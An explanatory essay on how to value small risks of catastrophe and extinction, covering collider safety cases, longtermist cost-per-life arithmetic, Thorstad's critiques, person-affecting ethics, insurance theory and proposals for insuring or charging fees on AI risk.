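They discuss dropping a pencil themselves. Since nobody knows of any way this could destroy the world, they say, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This works for an ordinary pencil, but the pencilet comes with a mechanism, however silly, that applies only to dropping it. A better answer is to base P(X|not A) on what the assessor would have believed without the safety argument, although this gives only a vague estimate. A physicist who had never read a refutation of pencilets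 would still give them almost no chance of destroying the world, because someone made them up and could have made up countless others. The mistake is in the estimate of 1 in 10, not in the formula.

Strangelets were a more serious possibility, since physicists had proposed strange matter for scientific reasons and Wilczek considered the production of strangelets "quite respectable" as a speculation. P(X|not A) may still be tiny. Suppose that, without the safety report, a physicist would give each of the panel's four conditions a 1 in 100 chance. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all four hold is one in 100 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, this adds only one in 100 billion to the risk, and an experiment with a stated risk of one in a billion easily passes the price test. But if a single mistake about quarks would make all four conditions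 true, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100, and the experiment would fail the test. The physicist also has to avoid counting the same reason twice. If the flaw in the safety argument is the assumption that strangelets are positively charged, that assumption can't also keep P(X|not A) low.

A laboratory can also reduce the correction by finding another argument for safety. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 2 in a billion, or 16 expected deaths, and the laboratory goes ahead with the experiment. But if one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million, and the laboratory cancels the experiment.

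CERN's 2008 safety case on black holes had this structure. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that black holes from the collider would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If they also lost their charge, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have consumed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but concluded that the safety report should not settle the matter. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Nobody had yet argued for a figure that low, though critics would answer that nobody had argued for a higher one either.

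Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example is 90% of one in a billion plus 10% of one in a million, or about one in 10 million, so the laboratory must still cancel. If that chance were 92%, it could go ahead. The correction shows convincingly that a stated risk of one in a billion isn't enough to decide on, but it doesn't provide a figure accurate enough to use instead.

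Some very small probabilities can be trusted. A lottery company can rely on odds of one in many millions because the reasoning is simple and people have checked it against many draws. Johnson suggests that judges, who can't check the physics, should ask how long and complex the safety argument is and whether its authors have a stake in the result. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team argue for safety and another try to prove the experiment dangerous, as Kent did on his own initiative.

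### Radiation standards and the asteroid test

Since neither group of physicists had said how small a risk would be acceptable, Kent looked for an answer in existing policy. Britain's radiation protection board told operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million a year. A typical accident might kill about five people, so the standard allows five millionths of an expected death a year. For a catastrophe that would kill 6 billion people, that limit corresponds to a probability of about 10^-15, or one in a million billion, a year. Kent argues that a risk-averse society should demand a lower figure. If it also counts future generations, which he roughly puts at 10^17 lives, the limit falls to about 10^-22.

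These limits are much stricter than the price test. At a risk of 10^-15, the laboratory's experiment would cause about eight-millionths of an expected death, which is worth $116 to prevent at the usual value of a statistical life. A government that applied Kent's limit would give up $10 billion in benefits to avoid a loss of little more than $116. Kent accepts that a limit of 10^-15 may be too strict once benefits count. Still, governments apply embarrassingly different standards to different risks. Johnson notes that American regulators often act when a private company's product has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. He contrasts this with the Department of Energy, which started its own collider after a report that called a 1 in 10,000 limit on the risk to everybody comfortable.

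The chance that a safety argument is wrong makes it almost impossible to verify that an experiment meets Kent's limit of 10^-15. If a safety report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion. Kent rejects the complaint that such standards would halt science, and thinks that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly reduced the upper limits on risk for Brookhaven. He is right that they could have, but they probably would not have brought those limits down to 10^-15.

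Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the collider with natural dangers. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and if one such impact in ten would wipe out humanity, the extinction risk is about one in a billion a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this or, in a stricter version, far smaller. The laboratory's stated risk of one in a billion equals one year of asteroid risk, so it is borderline. The corrected risk of one in a million equals a thousand years of asteroid risk and clearly fails.

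Kent sides with the critics who find the test irrational, though he says that many equally thoughtful people find it reasonable. He points out that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. The test also treats experiments one at a time. If a thousand laboratories each imposed a risk of one in a billion a year, each would be on the borderline, but together they would be a thousand times as dangerous as asteroids.

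People are trying to reduce the risk from asteroids rather than accepting it. Governments pay astronomers to look for them, and engineers are working on ways to deflect them. By the price test, eliminating a one-in-a-billion annual risk of extinction is worth about $116 million a year, so a government should tolerate that risk only if removing it would cost more.

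## Valuing the loss: the people alive now and the people who might come later

If the laboratory counts only the people alive today, cancelling the experiment at the corrected risk of one in a million costs about $1.2 million for each death averted. Counting everyone who might have lived later as well can bring that cost down to $1.

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made what he considered a conservative estimate of the number of future lives. If humanity stays on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion, there will be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 100 million lives on average. By the same count, removing the laboratory's one-in-a-million risk would save 10 billion lives, which gives the $1 figure. Even at the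 safety report's one-in-a-billion risk, cancelling would cost only $1,000 per life, and the experiment would fail the price test by a factor of about 14,000.

### Counting the lives that an asteroid survey saved

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. One of their examples is NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had spent $71 million by 2012 looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth. They follow Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* in assuming that an impact by an asteroid at least 10 km across has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. They calculate that every $100 spent on the survey lowered the risk of extinction by 5 × 10^-16. The number of lives this saves depends on how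 many people they expect to live in the future, and they give three estimates of that number.

| Expected future lives | What would produce this number | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | A small chance that people settle space or create conscious digital minds | 500 million | $0.0000002 |
| 10^18 | A one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system | 500 | $0.20 |
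| 10^14 | 10 billion lives a century on Earth for a million years | 0.05 | $2,000 |

For comparison, they estimate that a charity can save a life for about $4,000 by giving out malaria bed nets. By their lowest estimate, the survey was only twice as cost-effective as bed nets, and finding the remaining large asteroids would cost over $3 million per life saved.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports their result as fourteen cents per life saved, and asks whether it is really so obvious that people should decline to save lives at that price. The figure seems to come from dividing the whole $71 million by 500 million lives, but 500 million is the number of lives saved per $100. The highest estimate of lives saved gives a cost hundreds of thousands of times lower than fourteen cents, and the lowest gives a cost about 14,000 times higher.

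The largest scenario dominates any such average. If the Milky Way could hold 10^36 future lives, a 0.01% chance of settling it adds 10^32 to the expected number, and the probabilities of the smaller futures hardly matter. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 cautious. They also understand why readers might distrust an argument that relies on tiny chances of speculative futures, so they include the lower counts.

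### Surviving one century and surviving ten million

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as present ones and that decisions should be based on expected value. He objects that Bostrom and others have left things out of the calculation.

He starts by distinguishing period risk from cumulative risk. If the chance of extinction is r in each century, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)^N, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N. At 20% a century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Bostrom's billion years contain ten million centuries, and the chance of surviving them all at that rate is a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros.

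A project can add 10^-8 to humanity's chance of surviving a billion years only if that chance is at least 10^-8 afterwards. Solving (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8 for r, the risk per century, shows that the risk can be at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad prints 1.6). Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Bostrom's reduction looks tiny as a change in cumulative risk, but it is possible only if the typical century is about 100,000 times safer than they think this one is. Thorstad doubts that anyone alive today can do much about the risk a million centuries from now. If this generation faces a 10% risk, 100,000 later generations would have to face none for the average to be one in a million.

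### Background risk

A more realistic project lowers the risk in this century and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of doing this when every century starts with the same extinction risk, r. If r is 20%, a humanity that survives this century will survive four more on average, for a total of five. In general, the total is 1/r centuries. Lowering this century's risk by an amount d therefore adds d/r centuries of human life on average.

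Suppose each century holds 10 billion lives and the laboratory's risk is one in a million. Cancelling the experiment saves an expected 0.000001 × 5 × 10 billion = 50,000 lives if the background risk is 20% a century, and a million if it is 1%. The table shows the cost of cancelling per life saved, both at this risk and at the risk stated in the safety report.

| Lives counted | Cost per life at one in a million | Cost per life at one in a billion |
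|---|---|---|
| People alive now | $1.2 million | $1.2 billion |
| 10 billion a century, background risk 20% | $200,000 | $200 million |
| 10 billion a century, background risk 1% | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Bostrom's 10^16 | $1 | $1,000 |

If the risk is one in a million, every figure is below $14.2 million, so the laboratory cancels the experiment no matter whom it counts. If the risk is one in a billion, the decision depends on whom it counts. The experiment goes ahead if only living people count, or if later generations also count but face a background risk of 20% a century. It fails the test if later generations count and the background risk is below about 1.4% a century.

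This means that someone who thinks humanity is in great danger from other causes has less reason to stop the experiment than someone who thinks it is otherwise safe. The same holds for efforts to reduce overall extinction risk. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% adds half a century to humanity's future on average, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk altogether adds one century. Thorstad concludes that campaigners who stress how high the risk is may be helping their opponents' case, at least when they appeal to the size of the future. People alive today still gain more from a cut of ten percentage points than from a cut of one.

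These values would be higher if future centuries were better than the present one, but by less than one might expect. If each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half of the present century. Removing a tenth of a 0.02% risk would be worth 500 present centuries. Making the reduction permanent also adds little. Lowering a 20% risk by a tenth in every century forever would be worth only five-ninths of the present century.

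### What background risk does to a biosecurity estimate

Thorstad tests his corrections on a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme against biological weapons, laboratory leaks and natural pandemics. They assumed that the programme would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%, for example from 50 in a million per century to 49.5 in a million. They also assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years, so extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of life. With a starting risk of 50 in a million per century, the programme costs $250 billion ÷ (0.00005 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $50 for each year of life saved.

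That sum treats the million years as certain once people avoid a biological catastrophe. Thorstad instead allows for a total risk r in every century, of which the biological risk b is a part. A century of 10 billion people contains 10^12 years of life. If the programme lowers the biological risk permanently, it adds

10^12 × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

years of life. If it lowers the risk only in this century, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b / r. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the biological risk. The table leaves out the method with the highest results, which they acknowledged had serious flaws.

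| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | Total risk 20%, permanent cut | Total risk 20%, this century only | Total risk 1%, permanent cut | Total risk 1%, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 80 in a million | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million | $30–1,500 | $3,000–150,000 |
| 50 to 140 in a million | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |

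With a permanent cut and a total risk of 1%, the corrected costs match the original ones by coincidence. The permanent cut is worth about 1/r² times the value of a century, where r is the total risk. At 1%, that is 10,000 times, and there are also 10,000 centuries in a million years.

Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, while the best global health charities save one for about $100. If the total risk is 1% and the programme reduces it only for this century, most of these estimates still make the programme worth funding for a government, but a donor would do far more good by funding bed nets. If the total risk is 20%, most of the estimates make the programme too expensive for a government as well. The programme's cost-effectiveness therefore depends on the risk from causes other than disease, which the original calculation left out.

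### How many people there will be

Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of people a place could support by how long it could support them. Thorstad's third correction is to ask how many children people are likely to have. The average woman now has about 2.3, down from more than five in 1965, and a population eventually shrinks if the average stays below about two. In 2022 the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall.

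Mike Geruso and Dean Spears extended these trends. If the average settles at 1.66 children, they project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe. Bostrom's 10^16 is more than 300,000 times as many. If the laboratory counts these 20 to 30 billion people as well as those alive now, cancelling costs between $260,000 and $350,000 per life, close to the result with a background risk of 20%.

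Lesser disasters also become more important on this view. A large war or famine could reduce the number of future lives a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would, according to work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden that Thorstad cites and that has since been published as *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025).

Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will reverse the decline by making up a growing share of the population. He argues that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, that children often don't share their parents' preference for large families, and that such groups would need centuries to become a large share of humanity. He also doubts that technology will reverse the decline by making it easier to raise children. Washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours all made it easier, but birth rates still fell.

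Space settlement would make far larger populations possible, and how much larger depends on how fast people spread. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million on a sure gain of 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it on a slightly better chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumed that after those thousand years people would spread through space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending on survival then does more good if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad points out that settlers on an empty planet have little reason to leave. If they take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, about five light-years away, they spread 20 times more slowly, and spending on survival does more good only if the risk is below about 0.15% a century.

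Toby Ord replied to Thorstad in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Ord doubts that the number of people a planet can support is a good forecast of its future population, but thinks it is probably better than extending today's birth rates for millions of years. He adds that allowing for a permanent decline would hardly change the expected number of people. With a 90% chance of decline and a 10% chance of Bostrom's 10^16 lives, the expected number is still 10^15.

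### The time of perils

Humanity could face a high risk of extinction today and still have a long future if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they invent the means to destroy themselves, and that those that learn to control their inventions survive it.

Thorstad's formula for this case needs two more quantities: the number of dangerous centuries, N, and the lower risk in every century after them, s. Removing a risk d from this century adds

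d × [(1 − (1 − r)^N)/r + (1 − r)^(N−1) × (1 − s)/s]

centuries. The first term in the square brackets covers the dangerous period and is never more than 1/r. The second covers the safe period, and is the only one that can become very large.

If the extinction risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that, cancelling the laboratory's experiment costs about $1,250 per life instead of $200,000. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, it costs about $52,000 per life, and if it lasts 50, the safer period that follows makes almost no difference to the cost. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

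Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough for the risk to fall so soon and so far. Thorstad objects that they don't explain how this would happen, and tries to put a limit on what one kind of wisdom, countries acting as one, could achieve. United countries would take account of deaths everywhere, whereas each government now looks after its own citizens. But several countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so unity would make extinction at most 20 times as important to their governments, and the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor than that.

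Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the people who expect a high risk mainly worry about new technology. More research doesn't always make technology safer. For example, equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather let the others pay.

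Some also hope that people will spread to other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from nature at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from an engineered disease or a hostile AI that had overcome everyone on Earth. The distances between stars might protect people, but they won't settle that far apart for many thousands of years.

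Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by giving one system enough control to prevent every other catastrophe. This is a large omission, because some of his critics rely on that possibility. His other replies show that nobody has established that the risk will fall, but they don't establish that it will stay high. Ord thinks a permanently high risk is the more contentious assumption. Another participant in the discussion asked why, and called this question central to the disagreement.

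### A small chance of a very long future

An assessor who doesn't know whether the risk will fall has to average over the possibilities, and the resulting cost per life is much closer to the optimistic estimate than to the pessimistic one. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, mentions that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considered the Stern Review's assumed risk of 0.1% a year at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate, humanity can expect to last about 10 centuries in total if it survives this one. At a tenth of that rate, it can expect about 100. If the two rates are equally credible, the expected total is 55 centuries, which makes the laboratory's cost about $18,000 per life. Stern's rate alone gives $95,000, and a tenth of it gives $10,000.

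Ord uses the same reasoning to defend Bostrom. The project Bostrom imagines only has to help humanity survive long enough to benefit if something else makes the world safe for a billion years. Ord writes that Bostrom needs just a small chance of the world becoming that safe, "say 1 in 1 million", and that Ord's own estimate is much higher. He points out that the nautilus has been around for some 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur in nature.

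A one-in-a-million chance is too small for Bostrom's example. If humanity has that chance of living out his 10^16 lives, the expected number falls to 10 billion, and cutting the risk by 10^-8 saves 100 lives instead of 100 million. Saving 100 million would require a future with 10^22 lives, which means settling space. For the laboratory, adding a one-in-a-million chance of Bostrom's future to a background risk of 20% lowers the cost per life only from $200,000 to about $167,000. A chance of 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about $1,000, and a 1% chance lowers it to $100.

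The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes the argument with larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that, after escaping one disaster, it gets there before another strikes. Together, these odds make preventing the first disaster 100 times less valuable than if a safe future were guaranteed. But a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people gives an expected 10^48, and dividing that by 100 makes no practical difference. To cancel out numbers this large, the probability of a future would have to fall at least as fast as the number of people in it rises, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks nobody can be sure that it does.

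This reply succeeds against anyone who treats a risk of 20% a century as a known constant. But one reader objected that the case for reducing extinction risk used to be that dangerous technology threatened an enormous future, and that this reply makes the case also depend on a chance that some technology will remove all the other dangers. The reader expected many people, including donors, to find this much less attractive.

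The reply also brings back the problem of tiny probabilities, although how badly depends on the numbers. If the laboratory gives Bostrom's future a 1% chance, more than 99.9% of the lives it saves on average come from a single outcome, in which the experiment would have killed everyone and humanity would otherwise have lasted a billion years. That outcome has a probability of one in 100 million. Ord writes that estimates of this kind may be right as averages, but he concedes that they get much of their value from the extreme tail of the distribution and that people might reasonably doubt that averages are the right way to compare such prospects.

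Defenders can answer that 1% isn't tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper calculates that a 0.1% chance of surviving that long, with 10 billion lives a century, is enough for 10^14 expected lives. This is a fair answer for futures on Earth, because the smallest number in the laboratory calculation is then the one-in-a-million risk, which the calculation already included when it counted only living people.

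This answer is much weaker for the largest futures. Bentham's Bulldog also considers a one-in-a-trillion chance of vastly more than 10^52 minds, and even some chance of infinitely many. With numbers that large, no realistic doubt about the probability can change the result. Another reader pointed out that an infinite expected value can't guide a choice, because every option, including running the experiment, has some chance of leading to infinite value. Whether such small chances of vast value should affect anyone's decision depends on whether a probability can be too small to count.

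### People who will never exist

All the larger figures assume that preventing a life from starting is the same kind of loss as ending one. Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. A woman who dies in a catastrophe loses the rest of her life, but the grandchildren she would have had never exist, so they lose nothing. Someone who accepts this view multiplies the number of possible future lives by zero, so it makes no difference whether that number is 10^14 or 10^52.

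The view doesn't imply indifference to the future. If nuclear waste leaks in 500 years, it will injure people who are alive then, and they will have good reason to complain. However, Greaves and MacAskill point out in the 2019 version of their paper that even trivial decisions, such as when to cross a road, can change which people come into existence. A decision about nuclear power certainly does, so the victims of the leak might never have lived if the government had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the decision made them worse off. A defender of the view can reply that people should care about whoever will exist, even if they have no reason to make sure that anyone does.

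Another difficulty is that most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would only suffer, yet feel no duty to have a child just because it would be happy. If possible suffering counts and possible happiness doesn't, extinction can be good, since it prevents every miserable future life and the happy ones don't weigh against them. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that person-affecting views may rank extinction as modestly bad, neutral or even good. They are sympathetic to the claim that early extinction would be astronomically bad, but call it relatively fragile. The claim can fail even for someone who counts all future people, if suffering has more weight than happiness or if the average future life is not worth living.

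The best-known argument on the other side comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war kills 82 million more people than the first, an increase of about 1%. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, and most people who agree with him are probably thinking of the generations that would never live. Another possible reason is that extinction would end science, art and every project that living people hope others will continue. On a person-affecting view, some of this counts as a loss to the living, but the loss can't be multiplied by 10^16.

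A middle position gives future people weight, but less the later they live. If their weight falls by 1% a year, an endless future with 10 billion lives a century has the same value as a single century at full weight. The laboratory then pays about $1 million per life, close to the figure for living people alone. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that they knew of no moral philosopher who would defend such a rate, because the date of a person's life seems irrelevant to its importance. Thorstad notes that a high background risk reduces the expected value of the far future in much the same way, and that people can accept this without thinking later people matter less.

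If only people alive now count, the laboratory still cancels at a risk of one in a million, and a 10% risk of extinction from AI would still be an emergency. The argument is much weaker for small risks that are expensive to reduce. The asteroid survey, for example, cost about $24 million for each living person it saved from extinction, well above the price test's $14.2 million. But the survey also helped protect people from impacts that would leave survivors.

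For someone who counts only the people alive now, extinction also stands out less from other disasters. *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* considers a full-scale nuclear war, which would kill perhaps 5 billion people but usually leave survivors who could rebuild. To someone who counts only the living, killing 5 billion people is about 60% as bad as killing everyone, so a nuclear war twice as likely as extinction would be the more urgent danger. On the post's rough assumptions, preventing such a war costs about $1,250 per life saved.

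## Deciding how much to pay for protection: reasoning from insurance

So far the laboratory has valued each expected death at $14.2 million and compared the total with the experiment's benefits. Homeowners, however, pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose to fire, and economists consider this rational. If society should treat extinction the same way, the price test undervalues protection.

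### Pooling and premiums

Suppose 10,000 houses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a fire that does $300,000 of damage. The expected loss is $300 a house, although in any year an owner loses either nothing or $300,000. An insurer that covers all the houses expects ten fires and $3 million in claims. If the fires are independent, then in about 19 years out of 20 there will be between 5 and 16 of them, and claims will come to between $150 and $480 a house. With a million houses, that range would narrow to about $280 to $320.

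The insurer has to pay staff and survive bad years, so it charges more than the expected loss of $300, say $360. An owner who buys the policy therefore loses $60 a year on average, but can still be better off. Suppose the owner has $400,000, including the house, and utility is the square root of wealth. This function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A fire would leave the owner with $100,000, a quarter of the original wealth, and so halve the owner's utility. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that is as bad as losing 0.05% of utility for certain. Giving up 0.1% of wealth, or $400, lowers utility by about the same amount. The owner will therefore pay up to about $400, and both sides gain from a premium of $360.

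An owner with $10 million and the same curve would pay only $302, because the fire would hardly affect the owner's standard of living. People have good reason to pay well above the expected loss only when the loss is a large part of their wealth.

### Reserves and ruin

An insurer that charges enough to cover its claims on average can still go bankrupt in a run of bad years. In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg modelled an insurer that starts with a reserve, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random. Ruin occurs when claims exhaust the reserve. The mathematician Harald Cramér developed the model in the 1930s.

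The result depends on the loading, the percentage by which premiums exceed expected claims. With no loading, the insurer is certain to be ruined eventually, however large its reserve. With a positive loading, Lundberg showed that the chance of ruin at any time in the future has an upper limit:

P(ruin) ≤ e^(−Ru)

Here u is the starting reserve, and R is a number that depends on the loading and the sizes of the claims. If all claims are equal and u is measured in claims, R is the positive solution of e^R = 1 + (1 + loading) × R. For the fire insurer, a premium of $360 means a loading of 20%, so R is about 0.354. If the insurer starts with $3.9 million, enough to pay for 13 fires, its chance of ever going bankrupt is at most 1%. Doubling the reserve to $7.8 million lowers that limit to 1 in 10,000. If the insurer charged only $330 and started with $3.9 million, the limit would be about 9%.

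Reserves are this effective only if claims are independent and huge claims are extremely rare. If claim sizes have a fat tail, no value of R satisfies the equation, and a single enormous claim is the most likely cause of the insurer's ruin.

### Losses that strike together

Now suppose the 10,000 houses stand on one coast, and the danger is a hurricane that destroys 1,000 of them once every 100 years on average. Each house still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction each year and an expected annual loss of $300. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $300 million in a year with a hurricane, and selling more policies on the same coast would only increase that payout.

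Past claims are a poor guide to such losses, as several insurers learned when Hurricane Andrew bankrupted them in 1992. Most insurers now use catastrophe models. Modellers simulate many thousands of years of storms, calculate the wind at each insured building, estimate the damage from engineering data and work out what the policies would pay. The insurer can then estimate the loss it should expect to exceed in only one year out of 200. European Union rules require insurers there to hold enough capital to survive that loss.

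Holding capital is expensive. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $300 million at risk, the coastal insurer has to collect $15 million a year for them, or $1,500 a house. This brings the premium to $1,800, and an owner who would pay no more than $400 goes without insurance. A reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, can lower the premium by covering 100 such coasts in different parts of the world. If their hurricanes are independent, years with more than four of them will occur less than once in 200 years. The reinsurer then needs $1.2 billion in capital, or $12 million for each coast, and the premium falls to $360.

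The 1-in-200 standard would be terrible for humanity, because a 0.5% risk of extinction each year adds up to a 39% risk over a century. Regulators can accept a 0.5% annual risk of failure for an insurer because other companies can take over its policies.

### Where the analogy with extinction fails

The reinsurer made hurricanes insurable by pooling the risk to one coast with the risks to 99 others. Extinction risk can't be pooled this way because there is only one Earth. There is also no record of past claims from which to set a premium, and after an extinction there would be no policyholder to compensate and no insurer to pay. At $14.2 million a life, cover for the world's population would come to $116 quadrillion, about a thousand years of the world's economic output.

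Insurers decide what they can cover using a checklist based on Baruch Berliner's 1982 work. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that the criteria include whether losses occur at random, how large the worst loss could be, whether the insurer knows as much about the danger as the customer does, and whether both sides can accept the premium. The loss from extinction would be too large to insure even if it met the other criteria.

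Society can still pay to make extinction less likely, but that is prevention, not insurance. A fire policy leaves the chance of a fire unchanged and moves money from owners whose houses are standing to owners whose houses have burned. A sprinkler lowers the chance of serious damage but provides no payout. The argument for paying more than the expected loss depends on the payout, which arrives when the owner is poor and needs money most. An owner who buys a sprinkler and has a bad fire anyway is even poorer for having bought it.

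For rare losses this makes little difference. The owner with $400,000 would pay $200 for a device that halves the 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire, although it saves only $150 on average. But if the device lowered the chance from 90% to 80%, the same owner would pay only about $21,000 for an average saving of $30,000. With extinction, money that people save by skimping on prevention is also worthless to them once they are dead. That may be a good reason to spend more, but it is unrelated to the reasons for buying insurance.

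The price test already includes some risk aversion, because the $14.2 million reflects what people pay to reduce dangers to their own lives. Anyone who wants to add more must argue, as Kent does, that a great many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out.

### Insurers and AI

Many business policies don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover the losses it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to end it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and the policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most clients had not checked their policies.

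*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes an insurance market split over AI, with no clear standard. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, wants more nuanced wording and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some companies see an opportunity instead. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI tool performs badly.

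The exclusions deal with lawsuits over matters such as bad advice from a chatbot, so they aren't evidence that insurers expect extinction. But if thousands of companies rely on the same AI model, one fault in it could harm them all on the same day. Their insurer would then have to pay all their claims at once, like the insurer with 10,000 houses on one coast. Insurers may therefore stop covering AI long before anyone's survival is in question.

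### Charging for losses that nobody could pay

Governments have often taken on risks that private insurers would not. Under the Price-Anderson Act in the United States, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear companies jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes similar layers for AI catastrophes and points out that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest surplus. The surplus is weak evidence that the government charges enough, because even a fee far too low for a rare disaster produces a surplus until the disaster happens.

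A government may end up paying even without such a scheme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that results when companies expect a rescue. Its two conditions for this to occur in AI are a catastrophe large enough to force an emergency response and an industry so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up.

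Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the state should therefore charge AI developers in advance, and charge the riskier ones more. Nuclear operators' fees depended only on the maximum power of each plant, so an operator saved nothing by running it more safely. Under Trout's scheme, developers above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, the process that produces a new model. The fee would rise with the computing power used and the estimated probability of disaster.

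The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict, on average, that 5% of them will call a risk high, and 10% do, those 10% earn a bonus. In theory, a respondent who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still gain from understating the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

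Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that favours projects many developers support. If ten developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $100 million, but if one developer gave the whole $10 million, the government would add nothing.

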